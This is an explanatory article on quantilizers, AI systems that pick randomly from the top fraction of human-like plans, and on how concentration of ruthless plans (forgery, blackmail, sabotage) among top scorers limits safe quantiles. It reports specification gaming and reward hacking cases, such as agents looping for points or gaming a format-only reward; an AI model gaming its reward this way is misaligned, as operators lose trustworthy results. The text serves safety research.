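# How the concentration of ruthless plans among the best human plans limits safe quantilization

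## What a quantilizer is and why it draws on human plans

A quantilizer is an AI system that scores the available plans and picks at random from the best few per cent, whereas an ordinary optimizer picks the single best. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. The plans come from a distribution that the operators already trust, typically the plans people would make for the same task. The design relies on seriously harmful plans being rare among human plans. But a quantilizer picks only from the top-scoring plans, and harmful plans may be far more common among those than among human plans overall.

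### The trouble with taking the highest score

A maximizer compares every plan available to it and carries out the one with the highest score. This would be ideal if the score covered everything the operators care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, describes a system that is meant to make money on the stock market and is scored only on the money it makes. A plan that crashes the market loses no points for the crash, so the maximizer chooses it if it earns slightly more than the best honest plan.

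Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that meets the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student copying another's homework to get the mark. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases from simulations and games. In one, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. In Carey's own experiments, an agent playing video pinball trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced and scored indefinitely.

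Recent training runs show the same pattern. In one experiment from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model was trained to answer questions about charts with a reward that checked only the answer's format. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, but its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Under several other reward designs, the gains in reward also came disproportionately from answers that a better judge rejected.

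Harder selection makes the problem worse. Taylor's post *Another view of quantilizers* (January 2016) explains why, using the example of a paperclip factory. Within the ordinary range, a factory that makes more paperclips is more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely large number is probably doing something the owner would hate. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call this failure "extremal Goodhart", after Charles Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. They add that the failure may not appear while selection is weak. An operator who tests a system at mild settings and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned little about how it will behave at strong settings.

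### The definition

A *quantilizer* ranks plans by a *score* and picks one at random from the top fraction of a trusted *base distribution*, in proportion to each plan's probability in that distribution. Here, the base distribution consists of the plans that people would make for the task, each with the probability that people would make it. The score measures success at the task and may leave out harms. The *quantile*, q, is the size of the top fraction, so a smaller q means harder selection.

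Write D(a) for the probability of plan a under the base distribution. Sort the plans from the highest score down and go through the list until the plans passed so far add up to a probability of q. The quantilizer then picks

- a plan above the cut with probability D(a)/q,
- a plan below the cut with probability zero,
- a plan that straddles the cut with whatever probability remains.

Suppose people would choose plan A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, and that A scores highest and C lowest. With q = 20%, A and B each make up half of the top 20%, so the quantilizer picks each with 50% probability. With q = 10%, it always picks A.

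A reader of *explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether a superintelligent system could crowd the top of the list by writing thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous plan. It could not if the base distribution is sound, because a quantilizer samples plans in proportion to that distribution. The top fraction is a fraction of the total probability, not of the number of plans, and a thousand variants together have only the probability that people would propose any of them.

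At q = 1 the top fraction is the whole distribution, so the quantilizer imitates people. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to plans people might make. Carey notes that in the limit it takes the best-scoring plan among those with some chance of coming from the base distribution. At every q, it is unable to choose a plan that no person would ever make, but it can choose one that only one person in a million would make.

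### Why people's plans make a useful base

A system that only imitates people is about as safe as they are and no more capable. A maximizer may be far more capable, but nothing keeps its actions close to what people would do. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. The result, in MIRI's words, would behave like "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer".

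The institute's example is a system with the task of reducing cancer. It could lower the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to develop a tumour. A carelessly designed score might rank this plan first. Hardly any human researcher would propose it, so the base distribution gives it a tiny probability, and the quantilizer can raise that probability by a factor of at most 1/q. The same reasoning applies to plans to seize control of resources. A harm that people rarely cause should stay rare, as long as q is not too small.

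Quantilization also addresses an older worry, that a system aiming for a "good enough" result might decide the easiest way to get one is to build a maximizer. A quantilizer draws its actions from the base distribution, so if people would almost never hand the task to a maximizer, the quantilizer will seldom do it either.

The proposal is attractive because the operators need neither a list of forbidden outcomes nor an estimate of how harmful any particular plan is. Demski and Garrabrant compare the base to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected it. The operators do have to trust the base, and drawing it from human plans gives them a reason to. In *When to use quantilization*, a post of February 2019, Carey argues that a teacher may forget to mention some failure when writing down the reward but should not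 leave out mistakes that the teacher frequently makes. His paper turns this into the condition that the harm the score omits, averaged over the human demonstrations, stays below some limit k.

That condition limits only the average harm over the whole base. The harm could lie anywhere in the ranking, even entirely in the best-scoring plans. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant use this worst case to derive their bound on the error. Neither source claims that harm is concentrated this way in human plans, but the argument for a human base gives no reason to think otherwise.

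### Building the base from a model of human behaviour

No one can write down the probability of every plan a person might make, but a trained model can stand in for that list. One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* sketches how an engineer would build a quantilizer now. The engineer starts with a language model, or another model that imitates people, which seems safe to sample from, and a second model that scores plans. For q = 1%, the engineer draws 10,000 plans from the first model, scores them all and notes the 100th-highest score. The engineer then draws new plans until one beats that score, and carries it out.

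The same commenter mentions a shortcut called best-of-n, which draws n plans from the base and takes the one with the highest score. This only approximates a quantilizer. With n = 100, there is about a 37% chance that none of the draws lands in the top 1% of the base, in which case the chosen plan falls outside it.

For his video pinball experiments, Carey instead ranked 380 recorded human games by score and trained a neural network to reproduce the moves from only the top fraction. He points out that such a system only approximates a quantilizer, because the network learns from a sample of human play rather than the full distribution, and reproduces even that sample imperfectly. The mathematical guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, so it holds only approximately for any real one.

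The reference entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. Another commenter on the explanatory post thinks one should not be hard to make from a language model, though he expects it to perform poorly. Language models have removed much of the engineering difficulty, but the harder question is whether a model's plans have the same mix of decent and indecent ones as people's plans do. A commenter notes that language models learn from a great deal of fiction, which skews their predictions of what humans would do. A model trained on many thrillers may propose blackmail more often than sales managers would. Further training by reinforcement learning moves a model away from predicting people, so the natural candidate is a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

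A near-perfect predictor of one particular person would also be a poor base, because it would put almost all its probability on a single plan and leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. The base needs variety, and the obvious source is many different people facing the same task.

### Ten ruthless plans in ten thousand

Suppose a firm asks such a system for a plan to raise its market share. The base supplies 10,000 independently drawn human plans, so each has equal weight. A forecasting model predicts how many percentage points of market share each plan would gain, and the system ranks the plans by that number.

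Ten of the plans are ruthless. In one, the firm forges laboratory results showing that a rival's product is toxic and passes them to journalists. In another, it blackmails the purchasing managers of large retail chains into dropping the rival. In a third, it places an accomplice in the rival's warehouse to corrupt the order system before the holiday season. The forecast counts the customers who would switch, regardless of why.

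A *ruthless plan* is one that succeeds through serious deception, coercion, sabotage or seizing control that the operators would forbid and the score does not penalize. Ambition alone does not make a plan ruthless. The pool also contains plans to sell at a loss for a year, to buy the second-largest competitor and to enter six countries at once. Some of these are reckless and could sink the firm, but a board could discuss them openly and decide. The condition about the score matters too, because if the forecast subtracted the expected cost of lawsuits and exposure, the plan to forge laboratory results might drop to rank 7,000, where a quantilizer with a small q would never select it.

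The border between ruthless plans and the rest is not sharp, just as there is no exact point where exaggeration in an advertisement becomes lying. A strict board would count more than ten plans as ruthless, and a lax one would count fewer. The operators have to decide where the border lies before they count, because everything that follows depends on the count. Here the count is ten out of 10,000 plans, so the *overall ruthless share*, p, is 0.1%.

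With q = 1%, the system picks one of the top 100 plans, each with equal chance. Its chance of picking a ruthless plan is the share of those 100 that are ruthless, called the *ruthless share of the top*, d(q). If ruthlessness were unrelated to the score, the top 100 would contain 0.1 ruthless plans on average, and the chance would remain at 0.1%. If all ten ruthless plans were in the top 100, the chance would be 10%. The pool, the overall share and the quantile are the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference in risk comes from where the ten plans rank.

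### Tolerance and the smallest safe quantile

To judge whether 10% is too much, the operators set a *tolerance*, ε, which is the highest chance of a ruthless plan that they accept for one choice. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the ten ruthless plans hold the first ten places in the ranking. Ruthless plans then make up 10% of the top 100 plans, 2% of the top 500, and 1% of the top 1,000. The top 1,000 are 10% of all the plans, so the operators can set q at 10% or higher. The smallest q that keeps the ruthless share of the top plans within tolerance is the *smallest safe quantile*, q*, which is 10% here.

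The definition of q* assumes that the ruthless share falls as q grows, as it does here, but the share can also rise. If the ten ruthless plans were ranked 400 to 409, the top 300 would contain none of them, the top 409 would be 2.4% ruthless, and the share would not fall back to 1% until the top 1,000. The safe values of q would then form two separate ranges, which no single lower limit could describe. Most of the concern about ruthless plans is that they are concentrated at the very top, and in that case q* is the right number to look for.

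The phrase "the safe quantile shrinks", which is easy to misread, means that the range of permissible q, from q* to 100%, narrows because q* rises. If ruthless plans are concentrated at the top and raise q* from 1% to 10%, the operators must let the system pick from the best 1,000 plans, where the best 100 would have been enough before. A higher q* leaves less room for selection, and so less of the capability that was the reason for using a quantilizer instead of plain imitation.

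## Setting the quantile when only the overall share of ruthless plans is known

Operators who know the rank of every ruthless plan can find the smallest safe quantile from the list. Usually they will know much less. Suppose reviewers at the firm read a random selection of the plans and conclude that about one in a thousand is ruthless. The operators now know p, but not whether the ruthless plans rank high or low. They can still choose a safe q by assuming the worst possible ranking. This takes a single division, and it works because a quantilizer can raise any plan's probability by only a limited amount.

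### Why expected cost grows by a factor of at most 1/q

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a, and compare it with D(a), the plan's probability in the base distribution. By the definition, Q(a) equals D(a)/q above the cut and is smaller everywhere else. So for every plan

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Carey calls this the quantilizer property. In the earlier example with q = 20%, plan A's probability rose by the full factor of five, and plan B's by much less. In the firm's pool, every plan has a probability of 0.01%, and setting q = 1% raises this to 1% for each of the top 100 plans.

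Now give each plan a cost c(a), which can be any number from zero upwards. It stands for whatever harm the score leaves out, and the operators do not need to know it. Multiply both sides of the inequality by c(a). Because the cost is never negative, the inequality keeps its direction, and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the expected cost of the quantilizer's choice, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of a plan drawn from the base. This inequality is Taylor's guarantee. In MIRI's two examples, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the base at q = 10% and at most 100 times at q = 1%.

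Suppose each of the ten ruthless plans would do $50 million of damage and the other plans would do none. A plan drawn at random from the pool then has an expected cost of $50,000, so a quantilizer with q = 1% has an expected cost of at most $5 million. The expected cost reaches that limit if all ten ruthless plans are in the top 100, because the quantilizer would then have a 10% chance of picking one.

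### From expected cost to the chance of a ruthless plan

The same inequality limits a probability if the operators choose the cost suitably. Let a ruthless plan cost 1 and every other plan cost 0. The expected cost of a random choice is then simply the chance that the choice is ruthless. For the base this chance is p, and for the quantilizer it is d(q), the ruthless share of the top. Therefore

d(q) ≤ p/q.

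The bound is exact when every ruthless plan lies in the top q. Their order within the top q doesn't matter. With q = 1%, ten ruthless plans at ranks 91 to 100 produce the same 10% chance as ten at ranks 1 to 10. If only four of the ten are in the top 1%, the chance is 4%. When q is smaller than p, the formula gives a figure above 100%, so it sets no limit. With q = 0.05%, the system picks from the best five plans, and all five could be ruthless.

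### The division that gives the smallest safe quantile

The operators want the chance of a ruthless plan to stay within their tolerance, ε, wherever the ruthless plans rank. They can be sure of this when p/q is no greater than ε, which means that q must be at least p/ε. When they know only p, the smallest safe quantile is therefore

q* = p/ε.

For the firm, q* is 10%, the same as when the ruthless plans held the first ten places, because no ranking is worse than that one. With the same tolerance of 1%, other values of p give the following.

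| Overall ruthless share, p | Ruthless plans in the base | Smallest safe quantile, q* | The system picks from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | the best 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | the best 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | the best 1 in 10 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 100% | all plans |

In the last row, one plan in a hundred is ruthless and the operators accept a 1% chance of a ruthless choice. Imitation alone carries that 1% chance, which leaves no room for selection. If p were above 1%, even imitation would exceed the tolerance. Some smaller q might still be safe if the ruthless plans scored badly, but operators who know only p cannot tell.

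Only the ratio of p to ε matters, so a stricter tolerance has the same effect as a larger share of ruthless plans in the base. If the firm accepted a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, the last row would apply. An error in p changes the possible risk by the same factor. If reviewers put p at 0.1% when it is really 0.2%, a quantilizer with q = 10% may have a 2% chance of picking a ruthless plan.

The relevant p is the share of ruthless plans in the distribution the system draws from. If a language model stands in for people and proposes ruthless plans five times as often as they do, p is 0.5% and q* rises to 50%. Reviewers therefore have to check the model's plans, because a low share of ruthless plans among real employees would not show that the model's share is also low.

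### Limiting the chance or limiting the expected cost

A limit on the chance of choosing a ruthless plan treats all ruthless plans alike, however much damage they would do. Taylor's guarantee limits expected cost, to which a single plan can contribute more than all the others combined. Suppose nine of the firm's ten ruthless plans would each do $10 million of damage, while the tenth would do $100 billion by sabotaging the national payment network that the rival relies on. The expected cost of a plan drawn from the pool is then about $10 million, compared with $9,000 without the tenth plan.

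An operator who limits expected cost can find the smallest safe q by dividing the average cost of a plan in the base by the highest acceptable expected cost. With an average of $10 million and a limit of $20 million, q must be at least 50%, whereas the 1% tolerance allowed q = 10%. If the limit is $5 million, no quantile is guaranteed to meet it, because even a random plan from the pool exceeds it on average.

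A limit on expected cost can still allow a high chance of picking a ruthless plan. If each ruthless plan did only $100,000 of damage, the average cost in the pool would be $100, and an operator with a limit of $10,000 could set q at 1%. The system might then pick a ruthless plan one time in ten. A board that objects to blackmail even when the damage is small needs a limit on the chance of picking such a plan.

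Expected cost is also harder to estimate. A random sample of 1,000 plans has about a 90% chance of missing the plan to sabotage the payment network. If it does, the reviewers would estimate the average cost at perhaps $10,000, or at zero if they found no ruthless plan, when the true average is $10 million.

Operators can account for severity without averaging by setting a separate tolerance for the worst plans. Suppose the firm accepts a 1% chance of any ruthless plan, but only a 0.05% chance of one that would cause a national emergency. With ten ruthless plans in the pool, the first limit requires q to be at least 10%. The single catastrophic plan is 0.01% of the pool, so the second limit requires q to be at least 20%. To meet both limits, the firm sets q at 20%.

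### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

A quantilizer gives every plan in the top fraction the same boost. Taylor proved that when the operators know only the cost's average under the base, they cannot improve on the quantilizer's guarantee by favouring the highest-scoring plans within the top 1,000 or by weighing a plan's score against how unusual the plan is. MIRI's summary describes quantilization as optimal among the strategies that keep expected cost low in this sense.

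If a rule for choosing plans picks some plan more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, all of the cost might lie in that one plan, since the operators know only the average cost. The rule's expected cost would then be more than 1/q times the base's, and the guarantee would fail. So any rule with the guarantee must keep the probability of each plan a at or below D(a)/q, where D(a) is the plan's probability under the base distribution.

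A rule gets the highest expected score under that cap by giving the top-scoring plan as much probability as the cap permits, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 100%. This rule is the quantilizer. No other rule has a higher expected score with the same guarantee, or a better guarantee with the same expected score.

A rule could take the firm's top-ranked plan 5% of the time and otherwise pick at random from the best 1,000. This would raise the top plan's probability from 0.01% in the base to about 5.1%, a factor of roughly 510. The rule's guarantee would therefore be as weak as that of a quantilizer that picks from the best 20 plans, and that quantilizer has an expected score at least as high.

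Rules that always choose one plan do even worse. In the firm's pool, such a rule makes its chosen plan 10,000 times as likely. Carey points out that this problem affects many methods that add a bonus for human-like behaviour to the score and then maximize the total. As the number of possible actions grows, the probability of each one under the base shrinks towards zero, and the possible loss has no limit. A rule that sometimes picks a plan no person would propose has no guarantee either, because the average over human plans doesn't reflect how much harm that plan would do.

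The theorem assumes that the operators know only the overall share of ruthless plans. If they can recognise some of the ruthless plans, they should delete them, which makes the system safer without losing any legitimate plans. The theorem is also about expected cost, and limiting that is slightly different from limiting the chance of picking a ruthless plan. Someone who knows that exactly ten of 10,000 equally likely plans are ruthless could pick the top plan 0.9% of the time and otherwise pick at random from the remaining 9,999. Even if the top plan is ruthless, the chance of picking a ruthless plan stays just below 1%.

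If the top plan scored vastly higher than every other plan, this odd rule would have a higher expected score than the quantilizer with q = 10%, which picks the top plan only 0.1% of the time. But the rule multiplies the top plan's probability by 90, while the quantilizer multiplies it by only 10, so the rule's limit on expected cost is nine times as high. The quantilizer is the better choice for operators who suspect that some ruthless plans are much worse than others.

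### When hidden benefits undermine the guarantee

Besides harms, the score can also leave out a plan's good effects, such as lives unexpectedly saved by a new product. Carey therefore splits a plan's true value into its score and a hidden effect, which may be positive or negative. His limit k applies to the average hidden loss over human plans.

If hidden effects are never positive, the earlier proof applies directly, and a quantilizer loses at most k/q through them on average. Carey extends the result to hidden benefits of up to some limit c. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least

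its expected score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The last term is there because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. If most human plans have a hidden benefit of c, a few others can have very large hidden harms without pulling the average below −k, and the quantilizer might pick from those few. To prove the bound, Carey measures how far each plan's hidden effect falls short of c. That shortfall is never negative, so the usual factor of 1/q applies to it.

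Even small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee considerably. Suppose the firm converts all effects into percentage points of market share, sets q at 10% and knows that the average net loss from hidden effects is at most 0.1 points. If no plan has a hidden benefit, the quantilizer's expected loss is at most 1 point. If plans can have hidden benefits of up to half a point, the expected loss can reach 5.5 points.

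The guarantee disappears when hidden effects have no limit in either direction. Suppose a plan in the firm's top 1,000 has a hidden cost of $1 billion, and a plan at rank 5,000 has a hidden benefit of $1 billion, so the two cancel out across the whole pool. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks the harmful plan 0.1% of the time and never picks the beneficial one, so it loses $1 million on average. If both effects were larger, they would still cancel out, but the average loss could be any amount. Carey proves that the same can happen to every rule except pure imitation, since any other rule picks some plans more often than people do and others less often.

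He also considers the case where hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits do not. Either a maximizer or an imitator then offers the best guarantee. The maximizer takes the top-scoring plan and risks the largest possible hidden harm, while the imitator accepts the average hidden harm. A quantilizer in between scores lower than the maximizer, and it can still incur the largest hidden harm on every plan in its top fraction if benefits further down the ranking offset those harms in the average.

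Which case applies depends on the task. A plan for a small, contained job is unlikely to have enormous hidden benefits, so quantilization suits it. A plan that reshapes a market or a political system may have very large benefits and harms. MIRI notes that Taylor herself recognized that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

The bound on the chance of a ruthless plan still holds in all of these cases. Each plan counts as 1 if it is ruthless and 0 if it isn't, so hidden benefits elsewhere in the pool can't offset a ruthless plan. Operators who set q = p/ε therefore keep the chance within their tolerance, even without a guarantee about the total value of the outcome.

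### Choosing q by weighing score against guaranteed cost

A fixed tolerance doesn't account for how much the operators gain from harder selection. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of AI alignment, treats each value of q as a point on a trade-off curve between the expected score and the largest cost the operators might face. The operators can set a limit on that cost and take the highest score available within it, or they can subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the expected score and maximize the result. The two approaches give almost the same set of solutions.

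For a single choice, the second approach means picking the q that maximizes

expected score − η/q,

where η is the price. A natural value for η is the average amount by which the score overstates the true value of plans in the base, counting only overstatements. The expression is then a lower bound on the true value that the operators can expect.

Suppose the average forecast gain in market share is 1 point over the firm's whole pool, 3 points in the top 10% and 4 points in the top 1%. If the forecasts overstate the true value by 0.1 points on average, imitation guarantees 0.9 points, q = 10% guarantees 2 points, and q = 1% guarantees nothing, since the expression comes to −6. The firm should choose q = 10% of these three settings. If the average overstatement were only 0.001 points, q = 1% would be best, with a guarantee of 3.9 points. If it were 1 point, the firm could do no better than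 imitate.

Kosoy extends the idea to a system that takes many actions in sequence. She uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action moves the system from one state to another with known probabilities. Each state now carries an unknown penalty, and the penalties add up along the way. The base is a trusted policy, or way of choosing actions. The best policy, which she calls "quantilal", maximizes the expected reward minus η times a ratio. This ratio is the time the new policy spends in a state divided by the time the trusted policy spends there, taken at the state where the result is largest.

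This ratio corresponds to 1/q for a single choice, but the quantilal policy generally does not pick from a top fraction. It may also need to act at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never has to do. Kosoy shows that a computer can find such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than optimizing. Her result depends on the penalties adding up state by state, and it does not protect against harm that arises only from a particular combination of steps.

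### The matching bound for best-of-n

An engineer who uses best-of-n chooses a number of draws instead of a quantile. We can see how the risk depends on n by placing the plans along a line from 0 to 1, from lowest score to highest, with each plan's length equal to its probability in the base. Drawing a plan from the base is then the same as picking a random point on the line. Best-of-n picks n random points and keeps the one furthest to the right, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains in deriving the exact probability of each output.

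If the ruthless plans take up the last stretch of the line, with length p, best-of-n picks one of them unless all n points miss that stretch. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. If the ruthless plans lie elsewhere, the system may draw one and still prefer another plan, so the risk is lower. The chance of picking a ruthless plan is therefore at most

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is never more than np. For the firm's pool, with p = 0.1%, the worst cases compare with those of a quantilizer as follows.

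| Draws, n | Comparable quantile, 1/n | Quantilizer's highest chance of a ruthless plan | Highest chance for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.996% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 63% |

With a tolerance of 1%, the firm can make up to ten draws. For small p and ε, the largest safe n is close to ε/p, which is 1/q*.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) contains a case where the bound is exact. A model can produce only two outputs, a safe one and a rare unsafe one. A learned safety filter wrongly lets the unsafe output through, and a learned reward model scores it higher than the safe one. Best-of-n then returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the draws. With enough draws this becomes almost certain, however rare the output is. At the firm's p of 0.1%, about 3,000 draws would give a 95% chance of returning the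 unsafe output.

Best-of-n also guarantees that expected cost is at most n times that of the base. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives n × F^(n−1) as the factor by which best-of-n multiplies an output's probability, where F is the fraction of the base with a lower score. This factor is at most n because F is at most 1. With n = 100, it is close to 100 for the very best plans, about 37 at the edge of the top 1%, and practically zero for a plan in the middle of the ranking. By Taylor's theorem, a quantilizer with q = 1/n has an expected score at least as high under the same limit on expected cost. Best-of-n is easier to build and, as the table shows, has a slightly lower worst-case chance of a ruthless plan.

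Even with a more accurate score, n still needs a limit. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs optimally if the learned score mostly agrees with the true one about which of two outputs from the base is better. They measure performance by how often a judge would prefer the chosen output to a random one. They also find that a large n can still lead the system to exploit errors in the score.

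Rare ruthless plans barely affect this measure of accuracy. In the firm's pool, only about 0.2% of random pairs include a ruthless plan. A forecast could rank all ten ruthless plans at the top and still order more than 99% of pairs correctly.

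## Resetting the quantile when ruthless plans are concentrated in the top ranks

The bound p/q is the highest chance of a ruthless choice that any ranking could produce, and the true chance may be far lower. For the firm at q = 1%, the two can differ a hundredfold. Operators who rely on the bound may therefore choose a much larger quantile than they need, while those who assume that ruthlessness is unrelated to score may choose one that is much too small. To set the quantile more accurately, operators need to know how the ruthless plans are distributed over the ranking.

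### The ruthless share at each rank

Give every plan a rank u between 0 and 1, counted from the top, so that u = 0.01 marks the lower edge of the best 1%. Write r(u) for the ruthless share at rank u. In any one pool the plan at a given rank is either ruthless or not, so r(u) is the share an operator would find at that rank over many pools drawn from the same base. The ruthless share of the top is then the average of r(u) over ranks 0 to q:

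d(q) = (1/q) × ∫₀^q r(u) du.

Over the whole ranking the average is p. So p fixes the average height of the curve r(u), but not its shape.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a more general quantity, the probability that a quantilizer picks an outcome from any given set. When that set is the ruthless plans, this probability is d(q).

With no concentration, r(u) equals p at every rank, and d(q) equals p at every q. With maximum concentration, r(u) is 1 from the top down to rank p and 0 below it. Then d(q) equals the bound, p/q, for any q above p.

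Whether a larger q reduces the risk depends on the plans just below the cut. If r(q) is lower than d(q), those plans are ruthless less often than the ones above them, so including them lowers the ruthless share. If r(q) is higher, a larger q increases the risk, as in the earlier case where the ruthless plans held ranks 400 to 409. Because d(q) averages r(u) from the top rank down to the cut, it can stay above the tolerance well past the point where r(u) falls below it.

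### Ten ruthless plans, evenly spread or concentrated

Suppose first that the ten ruthless plans are spread evenly across the ranks, so the top 1,000 contain one. Now suppose that nine of the ten rank in the top 1,000, six of those in the top 100, and three of those in the top 10. In both cases, 0.1% of all the plans are ruthless.

| The system picks from | d(q) with an even spread | Ruthless plans when concentrated | d(q) when concentrated | Bound, p/q |
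|---|---|---|---|---|
| the top 1,000 (q = 10%) | 0.1% | 9 | 0.9% | 1% |
| the top 100 (q = 1%) | 0.1% | 6 | 6% | 10% |
| the top 10 (q = 0.1%) | 0.1% | 3 | 30% | 100% |

The even-spread figures for the top 100 and the top 10 are averages over many pools, since a single pool can't contain a fraction of a plan. With a tolerance of 1%, an even spread would allow any of the three settings. In the concentrated pool, the top 10% stays within the tolerance, but the top 1% exceeds it by a factor of six.

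The smallest safe quantile of the concentrated pool lies between those two settings and depends on the exact ranks of the ruthless plans. Suppose they hold ranks 1, 4, 9, 24, 47, 88, 190, 370, 720 and 2,600. The top 720 plans then contain nine ruthless ones, or 1.25%. The next 180 plans are all legitimate, which brings the share down to 1% at rank 900. Every smaller setting exceeds the tolerance, so q* is 9%. The firm has to admit those 180 plans purely to dilute the nine ruthless ones.

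Chemists searching for new drugs have a standard measure of this kind of concentration, called the enrichment factor. In virtual screening, a computer ranks a large library of compounds by how likely each one is to act on a biological target, and chemists test the highest-ranked ones. *Advancements in Ligand-Based Virtual Screening* defines the enrichment factor as the share of active compounds in the top 100 divided by their share in the whole library. A random selection has a factor of 1, and a top 100 with no active compounds has a factor of 0.

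For ruthless plans, the same ratio is d(q)/p. In the concentrated pool, it is 9 for the top 1,000 plans, 60 for the top 100 and 300 for the top 10. Unlike a chemist, the firm wants this ratio to be low. The highest ratio it can accept is its tolerance divided by the overall share, ε/p, which is 10 here, so the top 1,000 only just pass.

### How much of the worst case comes true

There is another way to write d(q) that shows how far a given ranking is from the worst one. Let g(q) be the fraction of all the ruthless plans that rank in the top q. In the concentrated pool, g is 90% at q = 10% and 60% at q = 1%. Then

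d(q) = g(q) × p/q.

The chance of a ruthless choice, d(q), is the bound p/q multiplied by g(q), the fraction of all ruthless plans that fall in the top q. With no concentration, g(q) equals q, so d(q) equals p. As concentration grows, g(q) rises towards 100% and d(q) rises towards the bound. It can't exceed the bound, because the top q can't contain more ruthless plans than there are.

Setting d(q) equal to the tolerance gives the smallest safe quantile in the same form:

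q* = g(q*) × p/ε.

For the concentrated pool this is 90% of 10%, or 9%. Because q* appears on both sides, operators can't solve the equation without knowing the ranking, but partial knowledge helps. Suppose the firm has good reason to believe that at most half of the ruthless plans rank in the top 1,000. Then at most half rank in the top 500, since those plans are also in the top 1,000. Five ruthless plans among 500 are 1%, so the firm can set q at 5% instead of 10%, whatever the order within the top 1,000.

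### A formula with one measure of concentration

Operators who don't know every rank can describe concentration with a single number, a, between 0 and 1:

d(q) = p × q^(−a).

At a = 0 the ruthless share is p everywhere. At a = 1 the formula becomes p/q. In between, each tenfold cut in q multiplies the ruthless share of the top by 10^a. With a = 0.5, moving from the top 10% to the top 1% makes a ruthless choice about 3.2 times as likely. Setting d(q) equal to ε and solving for q gives

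q* = (p/ε)^(1/a).

For p = 0.1% and a tolerance of 1%, the results are as follows.

| Concentration, a | Smallest safe quantile, q* | The system picks from, in a pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.01% | the top plan only |
| 0.5 | 1% | the top 100 |
| 0.75 | 4.6% | the top 464 |
| 1 | 10% | the top 1,000 |

Raising a from 0.25 to 0.5 increases q* a hundredfold, while raising a from 0.75 to 1 only about doubles q*. Moderate concentration is enough to rule out most of the hard selection that a score unrelated to ruthlessness would allow.

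When concentration is moderate, q* is also more sensitive to errors in p. Doubling p doubles q* in the worst case, but at a = 0.5 it quadruples q*, from 1% to 4%. Halving the tolerance has the same effect. Operators who rely on moderate concentration to justify a small q therefore need a better estimate of p than operators who use the worst-case bound. If the tolerance equals p, the firm has no room for selection at any a above 0.

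The formula fails at the very top of the ranking. It implies that the ruthless share at rank u is (1 − a) × p × u^(−a), which grows without limit as u approaches 0, but a share can't exceed 1. For values of a between 0 and 1, the formula therefore slightly overstates d(q). At a = 0.75, the implied share passes 100% only within the best 0.0016% of the ranking, which is less than one plan in the firm's pool. If we cap the share at 100% there and assume that the displaced ruthless plans rank far down the list, q* falls from 4.6% to 4.0%. At a = 0.5, the correction is too small to notice.

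The top-ranked plans may still all be ruthless, in which case choosing randomly among them offers no protection. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes such a case for an agent that moves between states and collects reward in them. One state is corrupt and yields a falsely high reward. Many different policies lead to that state, and all of them outrank policies that earn their reward elsewhere, so any policy sampled from the top collects the same false reward. Randomness helps only if the designers make sure that the policies they sample from get their reward from different states.

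The firm's forecast could have a similar flaw, such as crediting the firm with all of a rival's customers whenever the rival suspends sales. Forged laboratory results, a corrupted order system and a bomb threat would all make the rival suspend sales, so plans that use them would all go to the top of the ranking. If the cut falls below these plans, the legitimate plans that come next reduce the chance of picking a ruthless one, but if it falls among them, the system is certain to pick a ruthless plan.

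No single value of a fits the concentrated pool exactly. The top 1,000 plans imply a = 0.95, the top 100 imply 0.89, and the top 10 imply 0.83, so operators can go wrong when they extrapolate from one group to another. Someone who measured the top 1,000 and applied a = 0.95 to the top 10 would predict that 73% of them are ruthless, but the true figure is 30%. The opposite error is more dangerous. Someone who measured only the top 10 and used a = 0.83 would put q* at about 6%, where the pool is 1.3% ruthless. The formula shows roughly how q* responds to concentration, but a firm that needs q* to within a percentage point has to look at the ranks near the cut.

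### Ruthless plans that score higher on average

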